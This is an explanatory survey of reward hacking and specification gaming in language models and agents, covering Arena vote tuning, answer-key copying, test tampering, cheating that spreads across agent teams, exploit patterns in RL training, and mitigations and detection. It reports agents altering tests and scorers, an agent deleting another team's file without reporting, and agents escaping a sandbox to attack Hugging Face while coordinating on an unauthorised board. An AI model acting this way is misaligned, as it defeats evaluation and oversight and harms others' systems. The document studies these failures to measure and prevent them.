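Visitors to Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, write prompts and vote on the answers without knowing which models wrote them. The site ranks models by these votes, which gives developers a reason to tune models for voters. In April 2025, the site's operators said that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick "customized" to "optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

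*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) measured the effect of such tuning. The researchers fine-tuned three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, varying only how much of the training data came from Arena comparisons. They compared each version's answers to 500 difficult Arena prompts with those of Llama-3.1-8B, and tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Share of Arena data (%) | Win rate on Arena prompts (%) | MMLU accuracy (%) |
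|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30 | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70 | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, stayed flat or fell slightly. However, GPT-4o judged the answers in place of human voters, and MMLU doesn't measure whether the answers to the Arena prompts were correct. Some of the gain may reflect real skill at answering the kinds of questions Arena visitors ask.

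Votes also show which features of an answer people reward. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, analysed about 12,000 votes on chatbots that search the web. Answers with more citations won more often. For about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. In a statistical model of the votes, irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285). These are correlations, and answers with many citations may be better in other ways.

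Voters on scientific questions seem more careful. *SciArena* (2025), which collects votes on answers about scientific literature, found that voters clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), people judging answers to research questions preferred fewer citations overall and penalised mismatches between the text and the reference list. How easily padding wins votes therefore depends on the voters and the questions they are judging.

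*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) found that adjusting for style did not make a ranking of models track ability more closely. The study used about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site similar to Arena. Answers with bold text or more varied vocabulary won more often, even after the analysis accounted for which model wrote them. But across 38 models, the unadjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with a broad index of capability, compared with 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after also adjusting for length and language. The difference for formatting could easily be chance. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that style merely hides ability, and it suggests that voters favour more capable models to a considerable extent.

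*Factuality in the Arena* (Arena, 2026) measured the factual accuracy of individual answers more directly than tests of capability do. It used search agents to check more than 2 million claims from about 170,000 of Arena's comparisons. Models' vote scores had only a weak positive correlation with their accuracy scores, and most of the models that voters ranked highest did less well as accuracy was given more weight. Vote scores have risen over time for nearly every developer, but only OpenAI's flagship models have become steadily more accurate. Rising vote scores are therefore weak evidence of rising accuracy. The comparison doesn't cover how each developer trained its models, so it can't establish that tuning for votes held accuracy back.

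About 87% of the claims in ordinary chats were true, and answers contained five claims on average. If errors were independent, about half of five-claim answers would include at least one false claim, and a voter who doesn't look anything up could easily miss it.

Arena now offers a ranking that gives factual accuracy a default weight of 25%. An answer's accuracy score is the average probability that its claims are true, so adding trivial true claims could raise it. For example, an answer with four true claims and one false one would score about 0.8 if the checker assigned probabilities near 1 to the true claims and near 0 to the false one. Adding five true but trivial claims would raise the score to about 0.9 without correcting the error.

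## Question-answering agents with search and other tools

An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as web search or a command line, before it answers. Its score can depend both on its answer $y$ and on the state $s$ in which it leaves its surroundings, including any files that the scorer reads:

$$R(y, s).$$

Tools allow two kinds of gaming that aren't available to a model limited to writing text. The agent can find something that reveals the answer, such as an answer key or a file of stored results. It can also change $s$, for example by altering the test that checks its work. A perfect verifier doesn't prevent the first kind, because an answer copied from a key is correct, but the score no longer measures whether the agent can solve the problem.

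Most of the evidence about agents comes from evaluations of finished models, in which the score doesn't change the model's parameters. An agent may game an evaluation because training rewarded similar behaviour, in which case the training rewards need fixing. It may also do so because something in the evaluation prompts it, such as an answer the agent can access, in which case the test needs better protection.

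### Finding the answer instead of working it out

BrowseComp is a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the model's BrowseComp scores after an improved detection pipeline flagged "unintended solutions". Anthropic made a similar correction for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Model | Flagged solutions | Correction | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
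| Opus 4.6, single agent | 3 | Marked wrong | 83.97 → 83.73 |
| Opus 4.6, multiple agents | 11 | Re-run without the leaks, 8 still correct | 86.81 → 86.57 |
| Sonnet 4.6, single agent | 9 | Marked wrong | 74.72 → 74.01 |
| Sonnet 4.6, multiple agents | 11 | Re-run without the leaks, 5 still correct | 82.62 → 82.07 |

The single-agent corrections imply a set of roughly 1,250 questions, so the newly flagged solutions made up less than 1% of each run. Re-running the questions is more informative than marking every flagged solution wrong, which probably understates what a model can do, because the agents still got 13 of the 22 right without the leaked answers. A flagged solution doesn't show that the model set out to cheat, since an ordinary search for a question's wording can return a page with the answer.

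Leaks can inflate scores far more when solutions are easy to find. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity challenges. Under the baseline prompt, all but one cheated. Some agents searched for published solutions, and others read the answer from the evaluation's files. The models passed 41.5% of the challenges on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some of the searches are ambiguous because the baseline prompt did not yet tell agents not to search for solutions. An agent with web access might reasonably treat a published solution as fair to use.

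Agents may also act outside the test environment. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped their offline sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were meant to work separately, but about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised bulletin board, where they posted over 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer.

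### The effects of reasoning training and instructions

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measured gaming in eight settings, including the customer-service and missing-file tests described earlier. In another, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. A fourth compares how often an email assistant hides a message that recommends replacing it with how often it hides a similar message about a Slack assistant. Two settings use coding problems with one incorrect test. The last two are multiple-choice tests in which the model can see from the prompt that a wrong answer or a misaligned action will score highly. Grok 4 gamed the settings most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often.

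In four pairs of models, the version trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning gamed more than the earlier version. The increase was smallest in the OLMo pair, whose earlier version had already learned to imitate other models' written reasoning. On average across these pairs, gaming rose by 301% in the three coding settings and by 43% in the other five.

Training data for these models included mathematics and coding problems, so training may have rewarded similar gaming directly. It may also have taught a general style of reasoning that makes loopholes easier to notice. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues can't separate these explanations without access to the training runs. Greater ability may also explain part of the increase, since some earlier models made too little progress on complicated tasks to game them.

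Letting an already trained model reason longer had a weaker effect. All six models tested gamed more often at high reasoning effort than at low effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced gaming. The two Claude models gamed at least as often with no reasoning as they did at low or high effort. Longer reasoning can help a model find a loophole, but it can also give the model a chance to reconsider using it.

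Instructions helped in some settings. When the prompt told models to skip a task they couldn't do, the rate of invented summaries in the missing-file test fell to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for every other model. A similar option worked less well on coding problems. Forbidding the relevant trick nearly eliminated invalid sales but had a smaller effect on coding. Developers usually don't know every trick in advance, so real instructions will probably be less specific and less effective.

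In Kouremetis's experiment, the strictest prompt listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still cheated on challenges they passed, and some prompts made four models cheat more. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the evaluation's infrastructure. Banning one shortcut may lead agents to use another that is harder to detect.

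### Shortcuts when an honest solution exists

Three of the eight settings contain tasks that an honest agent can't complete. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) instead tested whether 13 models would take shortcuts when an honest solution was available. The agents cleaned data, searched logs, reconstructed files or made programs faster. The prompt didn't mention cheating or oversight.

Thaman sorted the shortcuts into six kinds:

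- using answers stored near the task
- altering the evaluation
- skipping or faking required steps
- exploiting a superficial format check
- tailoring work to the visible tests
- disrupting the scoring

In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain records from a large log. It found a grader's file that already listed them and copied the list. This took two tool calls, while extracting the records from the log takes about eight. Thaman marked the answer correct but separately recorded the shortcut. A benchmark that reported only correctness would have counted the run as an ordinary success.

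The table gives the share of evaluations in which selected models took a shortcut. The hard versions of the tasks required more work but offered the same shortcuts.

| Model | Standard tasks (%) | Hard tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| o3 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9 | 22.3 |

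DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a base model. V3's later training relied mainly on examples, while R1-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's rate is 23 times V3's, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because R1-Zero also skipped the training on examples that might have taught restraint. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found a gap of only 56% between V3 and R1, a related reasoning model. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but the smaller gap is a reason not to attribute the whole 23-fold difference to reinforcement learning.

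All 13 models took more shortcuts on the hard tasks, where honest solutions needed a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. The increases for the two Claude models could be due to chance, but the consistency across models supports Thaman's view that shortcuts become more attractive as honest work gets harder. Shortcut rates also rose sharply when agents had to complete five linked steps in a row. The fifth step was the first that the agents couldn't check, because the grader used hidden data or criteria.

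The breakdowns by model and task family are less reliable. Thaman reports a rate of 0.3% for one model on one family of tasks, but the stated sample sizes allow at most 95 observations per model and family, so a single shortcut would give a rate above 1%. Either some of the published rates are not simple proportions or the description of the samples is incomplete. The large gaps between models don't depend on these small figures.

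Protecting the test environment worked better than most instructions. Thaman restricted access to files, protected the scoring code, checked each step and varied intermediate results. The average shortcut rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed (83.2% against 82.8%). The automatic detector used fixed rules for known shortcuts, so both shortcut rates may be too low.

### Rates for current models

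Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives more recent figures. Gray Swan is a security company that tests AI models. Its reward-hacking benchmark measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. The table combines figures from both sources.

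| Model | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

The benchmark's misbehaviour rates cover tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing boundaries set for the agent. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't file a report. These categories are broader than copying an answer key, so the rates don't measure gaming of question-answering tests alone.

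The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance, but smaller differences may not be meaningful. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The average also depends on which 25 scenarios Gray Swan chose, so the 0.8% rate is not an estimate of how often GPT-6.2 Astra cheats in ordinary use.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on cybersecurity tasks and counted as cheating any action that went outside a task's scope or broke an explicit rule. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 475 runs per model, including 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

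### Copying a teammate's accepted cheat

Agents increasingly work in teams and can see each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether seeing other agents' work spreads cheating. Each agent received a programming problem with one incorrect test, so no honest solution could pass every test. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

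Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record, which labelled a teammate's code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, including the incorrect test. Among agents who could see an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who could see only honest work.

Some problems may be easier to cheat on, which would raise both the number of cheats in the record and the number of new ones. Experiments in which Vaid planted the record avoid this confound. Adding one accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 instead reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

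This spread required no new training, since the models' parameters stayed fixed. Vaid suggests that the "accepted" label acts as permission and that the cheat also supplies a working method. Both explanations have support. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, although the code was identical, but most agents still copied the cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated.

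The effect lasted within a conversation. When agents moved on to a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect depended on the earlier conversation.

Vaid also planted one persistent cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, even though no submission carried an "accepted" label. But all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the networks' second problem. About 80% of the agents across the study used GPT-5.6 Luna, so the rates may be quite different in teams of other models.

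Warnings from honest agents worked best before a cheat was accepted. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the existing cheat had no label, and 82% did if it was labelled "accepted". Vaid therefore recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before it is accepted.

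## How training finds a loophole

A policy in training usually has to find a loophole by itself, whereas an agent that sees a teammate's accepted cheat can copy it. The training update only reinforces outputs the policy has already written, so a flaw in the scorer matters only if the policy sometimes produces an output that exploits it.

### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues combine these two conditions in a number that developers can measure before training. A pattern's propensity, $\hat p$, is the share of the starting policy's outputs that match the pattern. Its false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of problems on which the judge accepts the pattern as a correct answer. The pattern's exposure is their product:

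$$\text{exposure} = \hat p \times \text{FPR}.$$

Multiplying by the number of outputs in a training step gives the expected number of rewards that the pattern earns per step. In these experiments a step has 256 outputs, made up of eight answers to each of 32 problems. Take two invented patterns:

| Pattern | Propensity (%) | False-positive rate (%) | Expected rewards per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 30 | 256 × 0.04 × 0.30 = 3.1 |
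| B | 1 | 90 | 256 × 0.01 × 0.90 = 2.3 |

Training would reinforce A more often than B at first, even though the judge usually rejects A. A developer who tested only the judge would worry about B instead. The exposure figures below are in expected rewards per step.

### Runs with planted habits

The policy in this study, Qwen2.5-1.5B, almost never writes degenerate answers on its own. Even a judge that accepted all of them would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 per step. To make them more common, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with 14 known degenerate patterns, such as the lone brace and "Thought process:". Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. These shares rotated across three versions of the policy, so every pattern appeared once at each level, whatever its false-positive rate.

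They measured how often each version wrote each pattern and how often each of seven judges accepted it. Then they trained the policies for 300 steps with the judge's verdict as the only reward. Three of the 36 main runs were controls with nothing planted.

Exploitation began in 12 runs. In all 12, the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. It also had the highest false-positive rate in 6 runs and the highest propensity in 2, but in 5 runs it ranked first on neither factor.

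These 12 successes are not fully independent, because the runs started from only three versions of the policy. The false-positive rate also predicts fairly well which patterns will be exploited. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, it ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 93.7% of the time, compared with 97.4% for exposure. Exposure has a larger advantage in predicting which pattern will be exploited first.

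The planted answers also made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data, far more than a developer would normally let through. Lyu and colleagues therefore added six runs with only two patterns each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the data. They chose each pair so that the policy wrote one pattern more often while the judge accepted the other more readily. The table shows one run for each pair.

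| Pair | Pattern | Propensity (%) | False-positive rate (%) | Exposure | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim that "advanced algorithms" confirm the answer | 2.13 | 61 | 3.33 | Yes |
| 1 | Claim that unnamed theorems prove the answer | 0.59 | 90 | 1.35 | No |
| 2 | "{" | 2.46 | 69 | 4.33 | Yes |
| 2 | "Thought process:" | 0.66 | 86 | 1.46 | No |
| 3 | Claim that unnamed theorems prove the answer | 1.40 | 90 | 3.23 | Yes |
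| 3 | Fake system notice | 1.87 | 30 | 1.43 | No |

The pattern with the higher exposure came first in all six runs. The false-positive rate alone would have predicted the wrong pattern in the first two pairs, as would propensity alone in the third.

Exposure also gives a rough idea of when exploitation will begin. In the main runs, the first exploited patterns had each collected a few hundred rewards by then, so a pattern that collects them twice as fast should take off in about half the time. The fitted relation between exposure $x$ and the starting step $t$ is approximately

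$$t \approx \frac{281}{x^{1.03}}.$$

By this estimate, pattern A should begin at about step 89 and pattern B at about step 119, if nothing else interferes. The 90% range runs from about half the predicted step to nearly twice it. All six runs with two patterns began within their ranges, but earlier than the central estimate.

Some flaws in rubric judges also seem to go unexploited because the text they favour is rare. In the test bed with planted biases, Wang and colleagues tried each of four biases on two datasets. In six of the eight settings, the policy began exploiting the bias between steps 68 and 478. In the other two it never did, although it exploited the same biases on the other dataset. Wang and colleagues suspect that the favoured text was too rare in those two settings for the policy to discover the bias in time.

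### Blocked patterns and later takeovers

If exposure determines which pattern the model exploits, blocking that pattern should lead the model to exploit another. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a fixed rule that rejected one pattern, and recorded their predictions beforehand. Predictions based on exposure correctly identified the first pattern exploited in three of the four runs, while predictions based on the false-positive rate did not identify it in any.

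In two of these runs, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most readily, and training still settled on the same pattern as before. In the other two, they blocked that original pattern, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later with a different one. A developer who patches loopholes one at a time may therefore gain very little training time from each patch. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) similarly reports that when two of three families of exploit were blocked, a policy that was already gaming its reward concentrated on the third.

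Exposure favoured the fake system notice, but this prediction failed. The judge accepted the notice 30% of the time and the policy's outputs overall 26% of the time, so the notice did barely better than an average attempt and had little advantage for training to reinforce.

The same comparison explains why a later pattern can replace the first one exploited. At the start of the runs with the second pair, the judge accepted about a fifth of all outputs, so both "{" and "Thought process:" did much better than average. As the brace filled more of each group, the average rose towards the brace's acceptance rate of 69%. "Thought process:" had an acceptance rate of 86%, so it could still beat that average. It began to spread 10 steps after the brace in one run and 130 steps after in the other, and by step 300 it had replaced the brace in both.

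In six of the study's runs, a second pattern later replaced the one the policy had first exploited, and each time the replacement had the higher false-positive rate. Some of these replacements had started with exposures of only 0.89 to 1.46, although no pattern below 1.92 was exploited in the main runs. Low initial exposure therefore does not guarantee that a pattern will stay unexploited in a long run. A pattern can only take over later if the policy is still producing it. In one run, a pattern with a higher false-positive rate had already disappeared from the policy's outputs, and the policy kept exploiting the first one.

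All of this evidence comes from one small policy, short runs, maths problems with whole-number answers and 14 known patterns. A larger policy might learn a pattern nobody has listed, and an exposure check can't cover a pattern that developers don't think to measure. The planted habits show what happens once a habit exists, but not how often such habits arise naturally. They evidently can, since Huang and colleagues' larger policy started printing braces without anyone planting the habit.

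### Why hard questions matter

GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group, so training reinforces an accepted answer more strongly on a hard question, where the judge accepts fewer answers.

Suppose the judge accepts a share $q$ of a group of eight answers, giving 1 to each accepted answer and 0 to the rest. The average reward is $q$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}$. An accepted answer then has the advantage

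$$A = \frac{1-q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

The brace's advantage is about 2.5 if it is the only accepted answer in the group, but about 0.54 if it is one of six accepted answers. The same reward therefore gives it more than four times the weight in the first case.

Rejected attempts matter as well. If the judge accepts a pattern with probability FPR, the pattern's average advantage is proportional to

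$$\frac{\text{FPR} - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

If the judge accepts a pattern half the time, this value is 0.75 on hard questions where the judge accepts 20% of answers, and −0.31 on easy questions where it accepts 65%. Training would encourage the pattern on hard questions and discourage it on easy ones.

Lyu and colleagues tested this by running each combination of main judge and starting policy on two sets of problems. The original policy had solved the hard problems in one or two of eight attempts and the easy ones in five to seven. Exploitation began on the hard set in 7 of the 12 pairs of runs and never on the easy set, even for patterns with exposures as high as 9.4. The two sets also drew on different sources of problems, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap. Some variants of GRPO skip the division by the standard deviation, but this wouldn't remove the gap, because an accepted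 answer would still have gained about twice as much on the hard set as on the easy one.

The order of the problems can matter for the same reason. In *SimHack*, a study of 325 training runs on programming problems, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found that gaming began earlier when easy problems came first. They suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when there are few correct solutions to compete with exploits. Gaming also began earlier when more answers were sampled for each problem. An exploit that the policy writes once in 1,000 attempts has a 1.6% chance of appearing among 16 answers and a 6.2% chance among 64.

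These results show a limit to what propensity can predict. One of Deng and colleagues' policies gamed its tests more often than another at the start, but took longer to game them in half its outputs. Exposure can be used to compare patterns within a single run, where the problems and settings are the same for all of them, but it is a weaker guide to when gaming will begin under a different training plan.

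Deng and colleagues therefore built a simulator that learns from a few runs that used less compute how rewarded outputs on one problem change behaviour on others. It predicted the median start of gaming with an average error of 11.3%. They used it to help design four problem orders, which delayed gaming by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orders. The loopholes remained, so reordering the problems allows more useful training before gaming starts but doesn't make the scorer safe.

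### Where the first habits come from

*CATCH* (Lyu et al., 2026), a study of programming tasks with built-in loopholes, also found that a model's initial propensity to game and the difficulty of earning reward affect when gaming begins. Some of that propensity comes from the examples developers use to prepare a model for reinforcement learning.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) traces such a case with an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test that checks the solution, and it can rewrite both. It can solve the puzzle, change the target to an easier one, or make the test pass any answer.

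To prepare the policies, the team collected 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Developers often filter examples this way. But o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution, and this filter doesn't remove cheats that pass the test. About 1.2% of the remaining examples, or fewer than 200, were cheats.

Without these examples, only two of eight models learned to game the test during reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B was one of the six that didn't. After fine-tuning on the examples, it still almost never cheated, but it began to within 100 steps of reinforcement learning and ended up cheating on 96.3% of problems. When the team removed the cheats before fine-tuning, gaming stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles without cheating, the best result of any remedy they tried.

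Llama-3.1-8B never learned to cheat, and several smaller models did so only modestly. For three small models, the team raised cheats to 5%, 10% or 20% of a fixed set of 2,000 examples. All three started gaming latest at 5%. This supports a dose effect that Lyu and colleagues' test left uncertain (p = 0.056), probably because so few of their runs were exploited.

The examples may also influence which loophole a policy uses. Qwen2.5-7B almost always disabled the test, as o4-mini had done, while Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target. These are different models, so the examples may not be the only reason. Qwen2.5-7B's cheating also spread to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. The share of its test-passing solutions that a monitoring model flagged as cheating rose from 3% to 38%, mostly because the policy wrote the visible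 tests' expected answers into its code.

Model families that are about equally able to find loopholes can differ in how readily they use them, even after training on the same examples. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes fine-tuning Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B on 13 types of programming exploit and testing them on 13 others. When told to look for exploits, both models found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of cases, and Qwen fewer than 5%. Qwen's lower tendency to use exploits without being told to may explain why Qwen 3 models learned to game the same kind of task so slowly in EleutherAI's earlier reinforcement learning runs.

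A model may learn to game rewards without seeing examples of it. Hu, Wright and colleagues report in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that training on documents that merely discuss a model's tendency to game rewards can raise or lower that tendency. They describe the work as preliminary.

### Gaming without changing the model

A system can also game a scorer while every parameter stays fixed. It only needs to try something, see the score and try again.

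In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a language model revise 23 college application essays. A second copy of the model judged each essay, giving advice and a score from 1 to 10, and the first copy then rewrote it. They repeated this five times. Human graders with a background in the humanities scored each version using the same criteria, without seeing the other versions of that essay.

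With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores climbed well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation were the only areas where both people and the judge found steady improvement. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still too high, but human scores were rising by the end.

Pan and colleagues suggest that the two copies share blind spots, so the writer drifts towards essays that both misjudge. Shared blind spots can't fully explain the gap, because a third copy of GPT-3.5, which scored each essay without seeing the earlier rounds, stayed close to the human graders. The gap also became statistically insignificant when the writer and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. Some of the inflation may therefore come from the conversation rather than the essays. For instance, a judge might raise its score because the writer followed its advice. Using a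 fresh judge for each draft would be a simple precaution.

Newer models do the same in games. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), agents played ten rounds of the word game Wordle, could remember earlier rounds, and could access the hidden solution. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often needed several rounds to discover this shortcut, but after using it once they almost always used it again. Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5 never used it. For the models that did, remembering one success made another attempt far more likely, much as a parameter update would.

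Automatic prompt optimisers apply stronger pressure. These are language models that rewrite another model's instructions and keep the versions that score best. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes one that worked on an agent for reviewing contracts. A judge compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers and gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms. The optimiser rewrote the instructions so that the agent surrounded every explanation with boilerplate full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more precise at finding faults in contracts. The suites scored this way had at most 19 cases each, so the percentages are imprecise, but such a large rise with no gain in precision is unlikely to reflect better contract review.

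In another of Wahi's cases, the optimiser was supposed to bring a judge's ratings of software closer to reference ratings, but it replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, so the surrounding software filled in a 3 out of 5 every time. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the judge's real scores had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system selected the broken prompt as the best.

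Prompt optimisation has one advantage over training in that the exploit is written in the instructions, where a developer can read it. *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* proposes using optimisers to expose exploits, then deleting the exploitative instructions and keeping the useful ones.

### Changing what a rewarded output teaches

Developers can reduce the risk of specification gaming by fixing the scorer or removing cheats from the training examples. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, presents a method that keeps the same scorer but changes the prompt after the model writes a response and before it trains on that response.

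The policy first answers a prompt that discourages the misbehaviour, for example by telling it not to write code that works only for the tests. Training then treats the answer as a reply to a prompt that permits the misbehaviour. In the notation of the policy-gradient update, this amounts to

$$y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{\text{discourage}}), \qquad \Delta\theta \propto A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{permit}}).$$

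The first prompt should make the policy less likely to game the scorer, so fewer gamed outputs are scored. If a gamed output still earns reward, the policy learns to produce it when a prompt allows it, which is less harmful than learning to produce it unasked. Rewarding an honest answer teaches the policy to behave well even when the prompt permits gaming.

The paper reports that the method kept models from learning four kinds of gaming: meeting evaluation criteria in ways that made chat answers worse, writing special cases to pass incorrect tests, overwriting the evaluation code, and flattering users. The models could still give useful answers. The effect isn't confined to one kind of scorer, since two of the four settings involve code and two involve conversation.

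Inoculation prompting, a related method described by Anthropic, adds an explicit request for the misbehaviour to the training prompts and removes it afterwards. The policy is therefore encouraged to cheat while it writes its training answers, whereas recontextualization discourages cheating at that stage. When Khalifa and colleagues tried inoculation on their arithmetic puzzles, it cut gaming to below 20%, but the share of puzzles genuinely solved dropped early in training and only partly recovered. Penalising detected cheats preserved more of the policy's ability to solve the puzzles. Khalifa and colleagues did not test recontextualization.

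Both methods need a prompt that describes the misbehaviour. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* argues that they become less useful when developers have only a general idea of what they want to prevent. The methods suit problems that developers already expect, such as flattery or tampering with tests. They would have helped less with the lone brace, which few people would have thought to forbid before a policy started printing it.

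## Detecting gaming by comparing scores

To catch gaming they didn't foresee, developers can score the same outputs with both the proxy and a reference kept out of training, and repeat this at regular checkpoints. The policy is probably improving if both scores rise, and probably gaming the proxy if the proxy score rises while the reference score falls.

One of the medical runs that Yang and colleagues trained without rubric dropout followed this second pattern. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini (the training judge) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (the reference) graded the 8-billion-parameter policy's answers to the same test questions. Both scores rose until about step 240. Claude's score then fell from its peak of 31.2%, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising for another 360 steps, to 72%. Over the run, the gap grew from 29 to 44 percentage points.

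### What a biased scorer can explain

The reference makes mistakes too, so a gap between the scores doesn't show which scorer is wrong. Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias in either one can't make the gap grow. Let $Q_s$ be the true quality of the policy's answers at training step $s$, and let $b_P$ and $b_R$ be the constant amounts by which the proxy and the reference overrate them. The gap is

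$$(Q_s + b_P) - (Q_s + b_R) = b_P - b_R,$$

which is the same at every step. They therefore ignore the size of the gap and look only at how the two curves move.

Scorers that accept or reject whole answers need a slightly different argument, because their bias usually takes the form of constant error rates. Their average score follows the formula given earlier for human approval. With $p$ again the policy's accuracy, and $t$ and $f$ the shares of correct and wrong answers accepted, it can be rewritten as

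$$A = f + p\,(t - f).$$

Suppose the proxy accepts correct answers at rate $t = 0.9$ and wrong answers at rate $f = 0.4$, while the reference has $t = 0.95$ and $f = 0.05$. If the share of correct answers, $p$, rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the proxy score rises from 0.55 to 0.65 and the reference score from 0.32 to 0.50. The gap shrinks from 0.23 to 0.15, although neither scorer has changed. If $p$ then fell, the gap would grow, but both scores would fall. If error rates are constant, the scores can't move in opposite directions unless one scorer accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones. Opposite movement is therefore better evidence of gaming than a growing gap.

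If a reference's bias depends on style, its score can even fall while the proxy score rises. Suppose training raises the true quality of answers from 0.5 to 0.6 but also lengthens them from 2,000 to 6,000 characters. A reference score that loses 0.05 for every extra thousand characters would fall from 0.5 to 0.4, while an accurate proxy score would rise. References that apply exact rules can have the same fault. The hidden checker that Lyu and colleagues used as their reference reads only a boxed final answer. If training had led the policy to leave correct answers unboxed, the reference score would have fallen without any gaming.

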